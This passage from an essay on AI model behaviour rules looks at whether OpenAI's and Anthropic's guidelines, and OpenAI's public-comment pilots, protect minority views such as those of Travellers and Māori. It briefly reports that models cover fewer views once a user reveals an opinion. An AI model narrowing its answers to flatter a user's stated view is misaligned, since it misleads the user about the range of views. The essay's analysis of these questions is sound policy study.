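OpenAI's value of care could work against minorities in some places because it includes following relevant social and professional norms. In a town where most people want to keep Travellers out, following the local norm could contribute to excluding them. The new version also has a section on using conversations and memories to understand what people want, which could help a model respond to the farmer in a way that suits her. But models already tend to cover fewer views once a user reveals an opinion, so OpenAI would need to check that attention to context doesn't make this worse.

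In both systems the company sets the outer limits, and businesses that build products on its models can change some behaviour within those limits. Anthropic counts damage to its own reputation among the harms an answer can cause, though it does not want Claude to favour the company when deciding how to help people. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) listed protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among its goals. A company that wants to avoid scandal has more reason to fear an answer that includes an offensive view than one that leaves out a harmless but unpopular view.

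### Asking the public about the rules

Developers could make their rules more legitimate by letting the public help write them. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which accompanied the February 2025 version, describes pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed and commented on proposed rules and examples of a model's behaviour. Their responses led directly to some changes, although OpenAI acknowledged that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

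The pilots show that public comments can change a developer's rules, but they are weaker evidence that minorities would benefit. In a random sample of 1,000 people, a view held by 1 per cent of the population would have about ten supporters, enough for the company to notice it. A view held by one person in 1,000 would be missing from 37 per cent of such samples. And if the company adopted only the changes that most participants wanted, even ten supporters would be too few to change the rules.

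A trial designed to protect minorities would recruit extra people from the groups that a rule affects and record their objections separately. For a rule on the petition, that would mean asking Traveller families as well as townspeople. The company could then publish which objections it accepted and why it rejected the others. Participants from a group such as the Māori should also be able to say they would rather the model did not speak for them.
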